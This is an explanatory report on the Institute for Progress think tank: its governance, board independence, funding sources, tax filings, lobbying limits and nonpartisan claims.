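# The Institute for Progress: funding, governance and nonpartisan status

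## IFP's legal form, board and leadership

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on American science and technology policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it and announced it on January 20, 2022, in the essay *Progress Is a Policy Choice*. They described its mission as accelerating "scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future". IFP calls itself nonpartisan and is funded by donations from foundations and individuals. Its staff publish research, brief congressional offices and advise federal agencies.

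IFP's founders, Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, both came from other think tanks. The economist Noah Smith interviewed them in February 2022 in Noahpinion's *Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress*. Stapp had been director of policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left group, after fellowships at the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law & Economics. Watney had been the Progressive Policy Institute's director of innovation policy, after working at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favor free markets. At IFP, they began with metascience (the study of how science is organized and funded), immigration and biosecurity. IFP's staff page, Institute for Progress' *Team*, lists five policy areas: metascience, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology, which includes artificial intelligence.

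Almost every account of IFP mentions Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It recommended its first grant to IFP in October 2021, three months before IFP's public launch, according to its grant record, *Institute for Progress*.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its adherents often rank problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and Stapp and Watney adopted that test for choosing IFP's subjects. In *Institute for Progress*, the data service Cause IQ gives "Institute for Progress and Altruism" as another name for the organization.

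The progress movement is a loose group of writers, donors and institutes who study what causes scientific and economic progress and try to speed it up. *To make progress, we need to study it* (Piper 2022) explains one of the movement's central ideas, that progress has not been the default in human history and does not happen unless people make it a priority. The libertarian magazine Reason named IFP as one of four fairly new groups at the front of the movement.

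### A charity without owners

IFP incorporated in Delaware in 2021, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized its tax exemption in 2022, according to *Institute For Progress*, a listing on the grant-search site Granted AI. It is a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities, so its donors can deduct their gifts. It has no owners who could sell it or collect its surplus, and donors do not get a vote by giving. A board of directors governs it, appoints the chief executive, approves their pay and can dismiss them.

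Unlike nonprofits whose voting members elect the board, IFP has no members, according to its 2024 Form 990, the annual return that most US nonprofits must file. On the form, which the data site Siviq reproduces, IFP also reported that nobody outside the board can elect a director and that no outside party has to approve the board's decisions, so in practice the directors fill their own vacancies. A major donor can still apply pressure by declining to renew a grant or by attaching conditions to one, but that influence is not part of the formal structure and will not show up in a list of directors.

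### Why there is a second organization

In 2022 the founders also set up IFP Action, a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts, but the organization may lobby for its purpose without a cap. A 501(c)(3) may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. Many Washington think tanks pair the two. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, describes the same arrangement at the liberal Center for American Progress, whose organizers added an "action fund" in 2004.

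IFP Action's spending fits that explanation. It spent $180,929 in 2024, including $107,500 on government relations, according to the return that Siviq reproduces. ProPublica's *Lobbying by IFP Action* names the outside lobbyists the group has hired.

IFP and IFP Action are separate legal entities, and neither owns the other. The same five directors sit on both boards and have appeared on every IFP Action filing since 2022, as Grantable's *IFP Action* shows. IFP Action has no employees of its own and shares IFP's staff and offices. In 2024, Stapp and Watney each worked about five hours a week for IFP Action on top of 40 hours a week at IFP.

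A charity should not use deductible gifts to subsidize a sister organization with wider lobbying rights, so IFP and IFP Action have to account for the staff they share. In their 2024 returns, IFP recorded $46,130 of income for "shared services", and IFP Action recorded an expense of the same amount under professional fees. At the end of the year IFP Action owed IFP $92,376. That is within a dollar of the sum of the 2024 charge and a $46,245 correction that IFP Action made for earlier periods, which suggests that IFP Action had booked both amounts but not yet paid either.

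### The board in 2024

IFP reported five voting directors for 2024. Two were the co-chief executives and three came from outside.

| Director | Position | Hours a week at IFP | Total pay from IFP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alec Stapp | Co-CEO of IFP | 40 | $266,345 |
| Caleb Watney | Co-CEO of IFP | 40 | $271,382 |
| Dan Correa | Federation of American Scientists | 1 | None |
| Zachary Graves | Foundation for American Innovation | 1 | None |
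| Tamara Winter | Stripe Press | 1 | None |

The Federation of American Scientists is a science policy nonprofit. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-of-center technology think tank, and Stripe Press is the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe. IFP's 2022 return, also on Siviq, lists the same three outside directors, so the board did not change in IFP's first years of public work. No director worked for Open Philanthropy.

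Outsiders therefore held three of the five seats. If IFP's bylaws let a simple majority of directors remove an officer, as is usual, those three could have dismissed either founder even if both founders objected. Many young nonprofits give their founders more protection.

The pay figures include benefits. Without them, each co-CEO earned $163,125 in 2022. Watney earned $202,500 in 2023, according to Siviq's *Caleb Watney*. In 2024, Watney earned $240,362 and Stapp earned $246,008, including a $20,000 bonus each. Their pay rose by about half in two years, while IFP's spending tripled and its reported number of employees went from 10 to 16. Amy Nice, IFP's distinguished immigration counsel, received $283,598 in 2024, more than either founder.

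Siviq calculates that this top salary equals 26.4% of IFP's revenue and ranks it above 94% of similar nonprofits. The revenue percentage is a poor guide because IFP's revenue varies with the timing of large grants and was low in 2024. The same salary is about 8% of IFP's spending.

IFP reported that its board reviews and approves compensation. It also reported that its process for setting the chief executives' pay included approval by independent persons, a comparison with pay elsewhere and a written record of the decision.

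### How independent the outside directors are

On Form 990, the IRS asks how many voting directors are independent, a term it defines narrowly. To qualify, a director must not have been employed by the organization or a related one during the year, or been paid more than $10,000 by either for other services. The director and their family must also have had no transactions that belong on Schedule L, which covers loans, grants and business deals with insiders. According to a note in ProPublica's *Concordia Summit Inc*, an entry on an unrelated charity, these insiders may include officers, key employees, their relatives and businesses in which they hold a controlling interest. Directors do not lose independent status by donating to the organization.

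IFP counted three independent directors in both 2022 and 2024, everyone except Stapp and Watney. IFP Action, whose board had the same five people, counted all five as independent in 2024. That appears to conflict with the IRS definition, because the same return lists the salaries that both co-CEOs drew from IFP, a related organization. The count of five is most likely an error on the form, and three is the better number for both boards.

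IFP told the IRS that it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, requires directors and officers to disclose their interests every year, and monitors compliance. In both 2022 and 2024, it answered no to questions about loans or grants to insiders and about business with directors, their families or entities under their control. It also reported no family or business relationships among its directors and officers.

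None of this rules out a financial tie between IFP and an outside director's employer. The clearest is with Correa's employer, the Federation of American Scientists, which IFP paid $180,041 in 2023 in "support for research", according to Cause IQ. That was about a third of the grants IFP made that year and about 6% of its total spending. Nothing in the record suggests that Correa gained from the money personally. The main recipient of IFP's grants that year was Dartmouth College, which received $367,994 and employed none of the directors.

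A payment like this would not ordinarily make Correa an insider under Schedule L, because the test is whether a person controls an entity, and a director does not control a charity simply by working there. IFP's answers for 2022 and 2024 cover the years before and after the payment, so they do not show how IFP treated it on the 2023 return. A director whose employer receives grants from an organization still has some reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the usual remedy is for that director to sit out the decision. Whether Correa did so is not public.

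Graves's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, received none of the grants that IFP itemized for 2023 and 2024. Cause IQ does not name it as a funder of IFP, and it is not one of the four foundations that IFP credits on its staff page. Both lists of funders are partial, so they do not rule out a gift from the foundation to IFP.

Winter's connection is less direct than Correa's. Winter works for Stripe, which Patrick and John Collison founded. *Institute for Progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists the Collisons among IFP's early donors, citing IFP's 2022 "About" page. The entry does not give the size of their gifts. IFP states that it accepts no corporate donations, which is compatible with gifts from the Collisons as individuals.

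Siviq's *Tamara Winter* lists a 2023 seat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation which, if correct, would link two of IFP's three outside directors to the same think tank. But Siviq matches people by name alone and warns that it may merge different people. The same entry lists a seat on a Colorado high school's music parents' association in 2013 and 2014, which looks like such an error.

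None of these ties disqualifies a director from counting as independent under the IRS definition, and none is evidence of impropriety. But "three of five independent" means only that three directors drew no salary from IFP and reported no insider deals with it. Directors who meet that standard can still belong to IFP's professional circle, and two of the three worked at organizations that, like IFP, try to shape federal science and technology policy.

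### The 2026 change of leadership

The founders' joint leadership ended in 2026. On July 9, Coefficient Giving announced that Watney had joined its staff (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Stapp became IFP's sole chief executive, and Tim Fist, until then its director of emerging technology policy, became president.

The effect on the board is less clear. Before the change, IFP listed Correa, Graves and Winter as its external board members, and it has announced no change to their seats. It has not said publicly whether anyone took Watney's seat. Resigning as co-CEO does not automatically end a term as director, though founders who leave for another employer usually give up both roles. If Watney left the board and IFP did not replace him, outsiders would hold three of the four remaining seats. If Fist took the seat, the balance would be the same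 as in 2024. The same uncertainty applies to IFP Action, where Watney held the same two roles.

Tax filings will show this only after a delay. The IRS received IFP's 2023 return in mid-November 2024, and on the same schedule it would receive the 2026 return in late 2027.

### Who decides in practice

Even a current list of directors would reveal little about how IFP makes decisions. IFP reported that its board keeps minutes, but charities do not have to publish them, so there is no public record of how directors voted, who abstained or whether the outside directors ever overruled the founders. The reported hours suggest that the board supervises from a distance, since an hour a week is enough time to approve a budget and review a salary but hardly enough to direct research in five policy areas.

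IFP's managers most likely set its agenda. Coefficient Giving says Watney managed IFP's work on metascience, high-skilled immigration and AI, a large part of its program. People who hold no office may also matter. IFP's staff page names 13 non-resident senior fellows, mostly academics, who, IFP says, give its policy staff "ongoing advice and mentorship". The page lists Open Philanthropy as the employer of one of them, Matt Clancy. Clancy is not on any of the officer lists, which do not have to include advisers.

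IFP does not post its tax returns on its website, according to Charity Navigator's *Institute for Progress*, but several free databases carry them. IFP provides its governing documents on request, and these should show how long directors serve and how many votes it takes to remove a chief executive. IFP Action reported that its own governing documents are not available to the public.

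## Who pays for IFP: grant records and tax filings

The Institute for Progress (IFP) names some of its donors but does not publish what they gave. Its staff page lists four foundations as examples: Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. IFP accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments. It describes the "vast majority" of its support as unrestricted, meaning it can spend the money on any of its work. The statement uses Open Philanthropy's old name, so IFP probably wrote it before the 2025 renaming.

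The ban on corporate money does not cover personal gifts from company founders such as the Collisons, or gifts from foundations that founders set up. Several of IFP's known donors made their fortunes in technology or finance.

A charity must list its large donors for the IRS on a form called Schedule B, but the public copy normally omits their names. In the copy of IFP's 2024 return on Siviq, every field about a donor, including the amount, is marked "restricted". Most public information about individual gifts to IFP therefore comes from the donors. US foundations must itemize their grants in their own tax returns, and some also publish them online.

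### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to IFP in October 2021, $2,215,000 over 18 months for research and advocacy on subjects including immigration and scientific research. The grant was initially smaller. The EA Forum's entry on IFP listed it as $1.6 million as of July 2022, and Open Philanthropy updated the amount that September.

In the second, much larger round, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years, all described as general support for IFP. It does not break down the total, but the breakdown can be reconstructed from the records of the organizations that paid the money.

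Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists a grant of $7,800,000 to IFP in March 2023. That leaves $1,541,660. The grant-search site Kindora lists two grants to IFP Action from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate organization that is itself a 501(c)(4). One was $1,200,000 for "development and research on various public policies" and the other was $341,660 for "AI policy". The three sums add up exactly:

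$7,800,000 + $1,200,000 + $341,660 = $9,341,660

The match is an inference, since Open Philanthropy has not published this breakdown, but amounts that agree to the dollar are very unlikely to be a coincidence. IFP Action also reported $1,541,660 in contributions for 2023, the sum of the two smaller grants. Kindora dates those grants to 2024, but its year labels appear to be one year too late. Its latest totals for the Action Fund, labeled 2025, match those that ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* gives for 2024.

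If the reconstruction is right, about a sixth of what Open Philanthropy described as general support for IFP went to IFP's sister organization, which can lobby without limit. Comparing the full $9.3 million with IFP's own revenue would therefore overstate Open Philanthropy's share of that revenue.

### The accounts

The figures below come from the two organizations' Form 990s, as Siviq, Cause IQ and Grantable reproduce them. IFP Action did not exist in 2021.

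| Year | IFP revenue | IFP expenses | IFP net assets, year end | IFP Action revenue | IFP Action expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,900,000 | $159,934 | $1,740,066 | – | – |
| 2022 | $970,114 | $1,201,769 | $1,508,411 | $500,006 | $399,746 |
| 2023 | $8,198,072 | $3,079,238 | $6,482,015 | $1,541,660 | $212,136 |
| 2024 | $1,075,917 | $3,597,698 | $3,658,868 | $9,035 | $180,929 |

IFP's reported revenue rose sharply in 2023 and fell sharply in 2024, when it ran a deficit of $2.5 million. These swings are mostly an effect of accounting rules. When a donor makes a firm promise to pay over several years, a US nonprofit generally records the full amount as revenue in the first year and lists the unpaid part on its balance sheet as money owed to it.

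IFP's balance sheet fits this account closely. A grant of $7.8 million paid in three equal annual installments would leave donors owing IFP $5.2 million after the first payment and $2.6 million after the second. IFP reported receivables of $5,212,051 at the end of 2023 and $2,600,000 at the end of 2024.

Spreading the grant evenly removes both the peak and the deficit. IFP's revenue would then have been about $3.0 million in 2023, against expenses of $3.1 million, and $3.7 million in 2024, against $3.6 million. So IFP was roughly breaking even in both years, as long as the installments kept coming.

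At the end of 2024, IFP held $882,274 in cash and money market funds, enough for about three months of spending at that year's rate. IFP Action received no contributions in 2024, but its net assets of $1.2 million would have covered more than six years of spending at its 2024 level.

IFP says its support is mostly unrestricted, but its 2024 return reports $2,726,376 in net assets "with donor restrictions", about three quarters of the total. The restriction was probably on when the money was due, not on how IFP could spend it. Accountants also count money as restricted when it is not due until a later year, and the last $2.6 million installment of the Good Ventures grant would explain nearly all of the figure. Good Ventures lists that grant as general support.

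### Whether the first grant also had two recipients

According to Cause IQ, IFP Action received $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022 for "immigration reform". It is unclear whether this was part of the first grant or additional to it. Good Ventures lists $2,115,000 as its part of the $2,215,000, and the remaining $100,000 is too small to include the $500,000.

IFP's 2024 return suggests the opposite. On Schedule A of Form 990, a charity tests whether its support is broad by adding up each private donor's gifts over several years and excluding any amount above 2% of its total support. IFP reported total support of $13,671,813, which puts the threshold at $273,436, and it excluded $1,441,564. If only one donor exceeded the threshold, that donor gave the sum of the threshold and the excluded amount, which is exactly $1,715,000. Such a round number suggests that there was only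 one such donor. Adding IFP Action's $500,000 gives $2,215,000, the full amount of Open Philanthropy's first grant.

The timing also fits, since the founders set up IFP Action in 2022, the same year the grant grew by about $615,000. The $500,000 probably came out of the first grant, with about $1.7 million going to IFP itself. That would make the $2,115,000 on Good Ventures' website wrong or out of date. Neither Good Ventures nor IFP has explained the difference.

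### How much of IFP's money came from one funder

IFP reported revenue of $12.1 million for 2021 through 2024. Good Ventures' $7.8 million and the first grant, at either $1,715,000 or $2,115,000, together equal 78% to 82% of that. Open Philanthropy's share is therefore fairly estimated at roughly four fifths. This estimate assumes that the whole $7.8 million went to IFP, that IFP booked all of it in 2023, and that no other Open Philanthropy money reached IFP another way.

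The estimate also depends on which revenue figure is right for 2022. IFP reported $970,000 in contributions in the main part of its 2022 return on Siviq but $2,545,000 on Schedule A, a difference of $1,575,000. Its spending total for the year is also $1,576,302 higher on the lobbying schedule than in the main accounts. Both gaps could be explained if IFP took in about $1.6 million on behalf of someone else, passed it on, and included it in the schedules but not the main accounts. IFP did not explain the gaps on the return. If the larger revenue figure is the better measure of its income, Open Philanthropy's share falls to between 70% and 73%.

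Comparing the grant with IFP's spending gives a third measure, which does not depend on when IFP booked the grant. An installment of $2.6 million would have covered 84% of IFP's expenses in 2023 and 72% in 2024. IFP relied less on the grant as it grew, but if Open Philanthropy had stopped paying in 2024, IFP would have had to close most of its programs or find other donors within months.

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's grants of $500,000, $1,200,000 and $341,660 account for all the contributions IFP Action reported from 2022 through 2024. Its only other income was interest. The Action Fund also supports organizations close to IFP. In the year it made the $1,200,000 and $341,660 grants, it gave $1,011,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, where IFP director Dan Correa works.

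General support gives IFP more freedom than project grants would, because the funder does not approve each piece of work. But the funder still influences whether IFP can continue at its present size. A think tank that gets four fifths of its money from one funder has reason to consider how that funder will see its work, even if the funder never asks for anything.

### Other donors

Besides the Collisons, the early donors listed in the EA Forum entry include Emergent Ventures, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund. Emergent Ventures is a grant program at the Mercatus Center, where Watney once worked. The entry gives no amount for the Emergent Ventures gift.

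Of the foundations IFP credits, Sloan has the best-documented gift after Open Philanthropy's. It gave $248,730 for a platform to connect federal agencies with researchers who study how science works, according to Cause IQ. The grant was restricted to that project, unlike most of IFP's funding. The charity-data service Impala lists the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, part of Arnold Ventures, as a 2024 funder of IFP but gives no amount.

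Together, these donors gave much less than Open Philanthropy did. Excluding the $7.8 million grant, IFP's 2023 contributions came to $398,001. In 2024 IFP recorded $949,304 in new contributions, probably mostly from other donors, since it had already booked Open Philanthropy's grant.

### The Bankman-Fried money

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund, which he and his colleagues financed, awarded IFP $480,000, and his foundation Building a Stronger Future gave it $300,000 for general support. If IFP received both grants in full, they made up about 27% of the contributions in its main accounts for 2021 and 2022.

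After the bankruptcy, lawyers for FTX tried to recover its charitable gifts so it could repay creditors. Some recipients gave everything back. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* that Stanford agreed to do so after talks with those lawyers.

IFP may have returned part of what it received. It recorded a $150,000 "loss on refund of contributions" in its 2024 tax return without naming the donor. The sum is exactly half of the gift from Building a Stronger Future, and a settlement for half would be ordinary in a bankruptcy. But $150,000 is a common grant size, and the refund could have gone to another donor. If it went to the FTX estate, up to $630,000 of the two gifts remains unaccounted for. IFP may have kept that money, returned it in another year, or never received all of it.

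### What donor-advised funds conceal

Some of IFP's money comes through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organizations should receive grants. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the payments. It must list its grants on its tax return, but it does not have to identify whose account each one came from.

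Impala lists Fidelity's charitable fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as sources of grants to IFP in 2024. Both sponsor donor-advised funds for many people, so their names reveal almost nothing about who chose to support IFP. The donor may be a retired engineer or the head of an AI company. Corporations can also open donor-advised funds, and outsiders can't check whether IFP's ban on corporate gifts holds for money that arrives this way. IFP may know who the donors are, because sponsors usually pass on the name unless the donor asks to remain anonymous.

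These funds can also make a charity's support look more varied than it is. Schedule A counts a grant from a sponsor like the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as public support, with no 2% limit, regardless of who recommended it. By that measure, 89% of IFP's total support from 2021 through 2024 was public. The percentage could not have been that high if IFP had reported the $7.8 million as a direct gift from a private foundation such as Good Ventures, because the schedule would have excluded almost all of it from public support.

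The $7.8 million, or most of it, most likely came through a donor-advised fund. Moskovitz and Tuna have used one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for other grants. Such a fund would also explain why Cause IQ lists only $715,000 from the Good Ventures Foundation. If so, the community foundation on Impala's list was passing on money from IFP's largest funder rather than giving its own. Impala's summary, which ChatGPT wrote, includes the claim that no single funder provides half or more of IFP's revenue. That claim is almost certainly wrong once the 2023 grant is spread over its three years.

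### Funding since 2025

The three-year support that began in March 2023 has run out, and the last installment was probably due in 2025. Coefficient Giving has not announced a renewal, though grantmakers often publish grants months after making them. IFP has kept operating and appointed new leaders in 2026, so it presumably still has funding.

Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund is the most obvious source of funding for IFP. It launched in 2025 with $120 million to spend over three years on economic growth and scientific and technological progress, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. The fund builds on the grantmaker's earlier work in housing and innovation policy, and its innovation policy program paid for both of the grantmaker's known rounds of support for IFP. The fund's donors include Good Ventures and Patrick Collison, who had each already backed IFP separately.

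Watney now oversees both that fund and Coefficient Giving's grants for US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's July 2026 announcement. In its profile of Watney, IFP describes its co-founder as a managing director at Coefficient Giving and a current member of IFP's board. An executive of IFP's main funder therefore has a vote in governing IFP and also oversees the two grant programs to which IFP would most naturally apply. Grantmakers usually handle such conflicts by having the person step aside from decisions about the organization. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving did not mention the board seat or say whether Watney would step aside.

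The funding of IFP's AI work is harder to trace. The only documented grant specifically for it is the $341,660 that went to IFP Action. IFP also helps direct other people's money to AI projects through The Launch Sequence, in which it selects proposals, develops them into plans and introduces their authors to philanthropic funders. The program's advisers include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. His role gives a senior figure at an AI company a connection to IFP that no list of donors would show, though it is not a donation and does not breach IFP's rule on corporate money.

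IFP's next tax return should help show whether Coefficient Giving has renewed its multi-year grant. The 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026, allowing for the usual extension, and the free databases generally add returns some months later. If Coefficient Giving promised IFP another multi-year grant in 2025, the return should show a jump in revenue like the one in 2023. A renewal in 2026 would not appear until the 2026 return.

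## What IFP's claim to be nonpartisan means in practice

A think tank that calls itself "nonpartisan" can mean at least three things: that it obeys the legal ban on campaigning for or against candidates, that it works with both parties, or that it has no political outlook and takes no side on which policies are best.

IFP says it obeys the ban on campaigning, and it told the IRS that it did none in 2022 or 2024. Its 2024 return, reproduced on Siviq, calls it a "non-partisan think tank" that works with policymakers "across the political spectrum". It does not claim to be neutral on policy. Its 2022 return, also on Siviq, describes it as a "research and advocacy organization", and advocacy means promoting particular policies.

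### The campaign ban and the limit on lobbying

A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose a candidate for public office, whether by endorsement, donation or published statement. Even a small amount of campaigning breaks the rule, and the IRS can revoke the charity's tax exemption. The ban applies to the organization, so employees may still donate or volunteer in their own time. Every charitable think tank in Washington has to obey the same ban, so IFP's compliance does little to distinguish it from the others.

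IFP Action has more freedom, because a 501(c)(4) may take part in campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity. In its return on Siviq, it reported no campaigning in 2024. That is slightly better evidence of restraint, since IFP Action was allowed to campaign.

The rules on lobbying are looser. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, a phrase that Congress never defined. Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a spending test instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The test sets a dollar limit that rises with the charity's expenses, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. For IFP's 2024 expenses of $3,597,698, the calculation is:

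| Part of IFP's expenses | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2,097,698 | 5% | $104,885 |
| Total | | $329,885 |

No more than a quarter of the total, in this case $82,471, may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which urges the public to pressure legislators. Direct lobbying addresses legislators and their staff.

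Charities report campaigning and lobbying on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024), which has separate parts for charities that chose the spending test and those that did not. IFP filled in the part for the spending test and gave its limit as $329,885, so it has evidently chosen the test. It reported spending $46,130 on lobbying in 2024, all of it direct, which was 14% of its limit and 1.3% of its expenses.

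IFP's lobbying was also well under the limit in earlier years. It reported spending $22,592 in 2022, all on grassroots lobbying, and $34,194 in 2023, all on direct lobbying. The limits it reported for those years look wrong. Its 2023 limit, $195,177, is what the formula gives for its 2022 expenses, and its 2022 limit is based on a spending total from that year's lobbying schedule that is higher than the one in the main accounts, with no explanation. Based on the main accounts, the limits were about $195,000 in 2022 and $304,000 in 2023. IFP used 11% to 12% of each, so the apparent errors don't affect whether it complied.

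These sums are small partly because the tax code defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation. A charity can file comments on a proposed regulation, or advise an agency on how to use its existing powers, and none of the cost counts toward the limit. Research on a bill is also exempt if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge readers to contact legislators.

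Much of IFP's work fits these exemptions. On its staff page, IFP lists technical assistance to federal agencies and "educational briefings on Capitol Hill" among its main activities, and it judges itself by its effect on policy rather than by how many papers it publishes. The $46,130 is a fair measure of what the tax code calls lobbying, but it greatly understates how much of its budget IFP spends on changing what the government does.

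### What IFP Action paid for

IFP Action spent $792,811 from 2022 through 2024, including $505,000, nearly two thirds, on grants. According to Grantable, it made one grant of $385,000 in 2022, one of $120,000 in 2023 and none in 2024. Both went to Humanity Forward, an advocacy group that Andrew Yang founded after running for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Cause IQ matches the larger grant to the Humanity Forward Foundation, a charity that the Hewlett Foundation's *Humanity Forward* (2023) describes as doing "nonpartisan policy education work".

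The 2022 grant was probably related to immigration. It passed on more than three quarters of the $500,000 that IFP Action had received that year for "immigration reform". Humanity Forward was already paying an outside firm, Thorn Run Partners, to lobby Congress. Lobbying reports collected by ProPublica show that the firm added high-skilled immigration to its list of issues in the second quarter of 2022, when Congress was negotiating a large bill on science and competition with China.

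But the timing does not prove that IFP Action's money paid for that lobbying. The reports list the client only as "Humanity Forward", which may be a different legal entity from the foundation. Thorn Run was also lobbying for the group on the child tax credit, carbon pricing, prescription drugs and the counting of electoral votes, several of which were priorities of the Biden administration. IFP Action labeled its 2023 grant an "operations grant", so the money could have supported any of Humanity Forward's work. Of everything IFP and IFP Action have paid for, these grants come closest to helping one party's agenda, though IFP Action may also have been paying an ally to work on visas.

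In 2023, IFP Action also paid $76,500 for outside services, according to Siviq. By 2024 it had stopped making grants, and its program spending consisted of the $107,500 for government relations and the $46,130 that IFP charged it for shared services. IFP reported exactly $46,130 in lobbying of its own, so it most likely counted the staff time it billed to IFP Action as lobbying. Adding the two organizations' figures would then count that time twice. With that time counted once, they spent at most $153,630 on lobbying and government relations in 2024, about 4% of their combined expenses.

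IFP Action's outside lobbyists have come from both parties. ProPublica lists a team, registered to seek more visas for science and technology workers, that included a former chief of staff to Democratic Senator Herb Kohl and a former aide to Republican Congressman Robert Pittenger. Ridge Path Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) names two lobbyists, one of whom had worked in Congress for Roy Blunt and the other for John Cornyn, both Republicans. They registered to lobby for IFP Action on "High-Skilled Labor and Visa Policies" in March 2026, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. IFP Action was lobbying on the same issue through people who could get a hearing from those in power.

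### The founders' approach to the two parties

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney had contacts on both the left and the right before they founded IFP. Both came from the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, and Watney had earlier worked at the free-market R Street Institute and Mercatus Center. Watney's articles have appeared in The Atlantic, Politico and the conservative magazine National Review, according to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists. One of IFP's outside directors is also from a right-of-center think tank.

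The founders' political backgrounds do differ, but they range only from the center-left to the free-market right. Neither founder came from the labor movement, the environmental movement or the nationalist right, which are likely sources of much of the opposition to IFP's policies.

In their 2022 interview with Noahpinion, the founders explained how they meant to work with both parties. Watney agreed with the "Secret Congress" theory, which holds that Congress is most likely to act on issues that stay off cable news and the front pages. Once an issue becomes part of the culture war, politicians start to oppose it because the other side supports it. But Watney also thought an idea needs enough attention for congressional staff to see that it is acceptable within their party, worth their time and useful for goals they already have.

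Watney wanted "transpartisan" support for practical reasons. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a program that only one party supports may lose its funding when the other takes power. Watney gave the example of pandemic prevention, which would be of little use if the government paid for it only when one party was in power. On this view, IFP can work with both parties to get policies adopted and keep them in place without giving both parties' ideas equal weight.

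The quiet approach also makes IFP's influence harder to see, because voters seldom learn who suggested a clause in a huge must-pass bill. Watney said that a think tank can at best make a few small changes to such a bill or nudge a new regulation, and that these changes matter because the federal government is so large.

Noah Smith, the interviewer, asked how IFP would answer critics on the left, the nationalist right and the libertarian right. Stapp defended the same policies with a different argument for each group. His answer to the left was that new technology could feed the hungry, house the homeless and help solve climate change. His answer to the nationalist right was that IFP's focus was "explicitly pro-America" and would create working-class jobs. His answer to libertarians was that IFP would tie its proposals to specific market failures.

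### IFP's positions under Biden and Trump

IFP has worked under two presidents, Joe Biden until January 2025 and Donald Trump since then. It has both supported and opposed each administration.

Under Biden, IFP backed the goal of rebuilding American chip manufacturing but argued that this would require more skilled immigrants. Jeremy Neufeld, who works on immigration at IFP, called for changes that would bring in more foreign scientists and engineers to complement the money in the CHIPS Act. IFP's staff also criticized the administration. Nikki Teran, then a biosecurity fellow at IFP, blamed administrative failures for the lack of vaccines and treatments in the 2022 mpox outbreak. In August 2022, days after Biden signed a law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices, Watney and IFP's Heidi Williams warned in The Washington Post that such reforms can hurt innovation. They also proposed a public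 fund for biomedical innovation at ARPA-H, a research agency that Biden had championed.

IFP's sharpest disagreement with the Trump administration has been over immigration. In 2026 the administration proposed a fee of about $103,000 for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and one of $100,000 for STEM OPT, which lets foreign graduates in science and engineering work in the United States after their studies. In a paper listed on its homepage, IFP argued that the STEM OPT fee would "devastate" the country's most important source of global talent. Its paper on the H-1B fee has a milder title and is a set of questions and answers on the proposal's legal basis and likely effects. IFP has also published a guide to an alternative way of setting wage requirements for skilled immigrants, based on their experience.

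On other subjects IFP has tried to help the same administration succeed. In July 2026 it advised the Department of Energy on choosing priorities for the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for applying AI to scientific research. In October it published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which argues that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 using powers it already has. The proposal is therefore aimed mainly at the executive branch, and advice of that kind does not count as lobbying under the tax code.

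IFP also welcomed that month's permitting deal in Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet". Permitting suits the founders' strategy because it is technical and rarely leads the news, and because each party has projects it wants to build faster.

Skilled immigration is the best test of whether IFP follows a party, because it has taken the same position under both presidents. It asked Biden to admit more skilled immigrants and then opposed Trump's fees, even though it needs the Trump administration's cooperation on AI and infrastructure. A group that put a party first would more likely have softened its position when that party's president disagreed. But published papers are limited evidence of cross-party work, because they show IFP's views but not which congressional offices it briefs or how often each party takes its advice.

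### Whether a nonpartisan group can have a program

One objection to IFP calling itself nonpartisan is that an organization can work with both parties and still pursue a definite program. IFP wants faster building, more skilled immigration and a larger American lead in AI, and each of these goals has serious opponents. Some Republicans want fewer foreign workers of any kind. Many environmental groups rely on the reviews that IFP wants to shorten, and in June 2026 IFP proposed letting agencies do their own environmental reviews to speed up transit projects. People who think AI is advancing too fast may not want the government to help American companies move further ahead. Critics of the wider abundance movement go further and call the movement a faction within the Democratic Party. To these opponents, "nonpartisan" can sound like a claim that IFP's program is just good sense.

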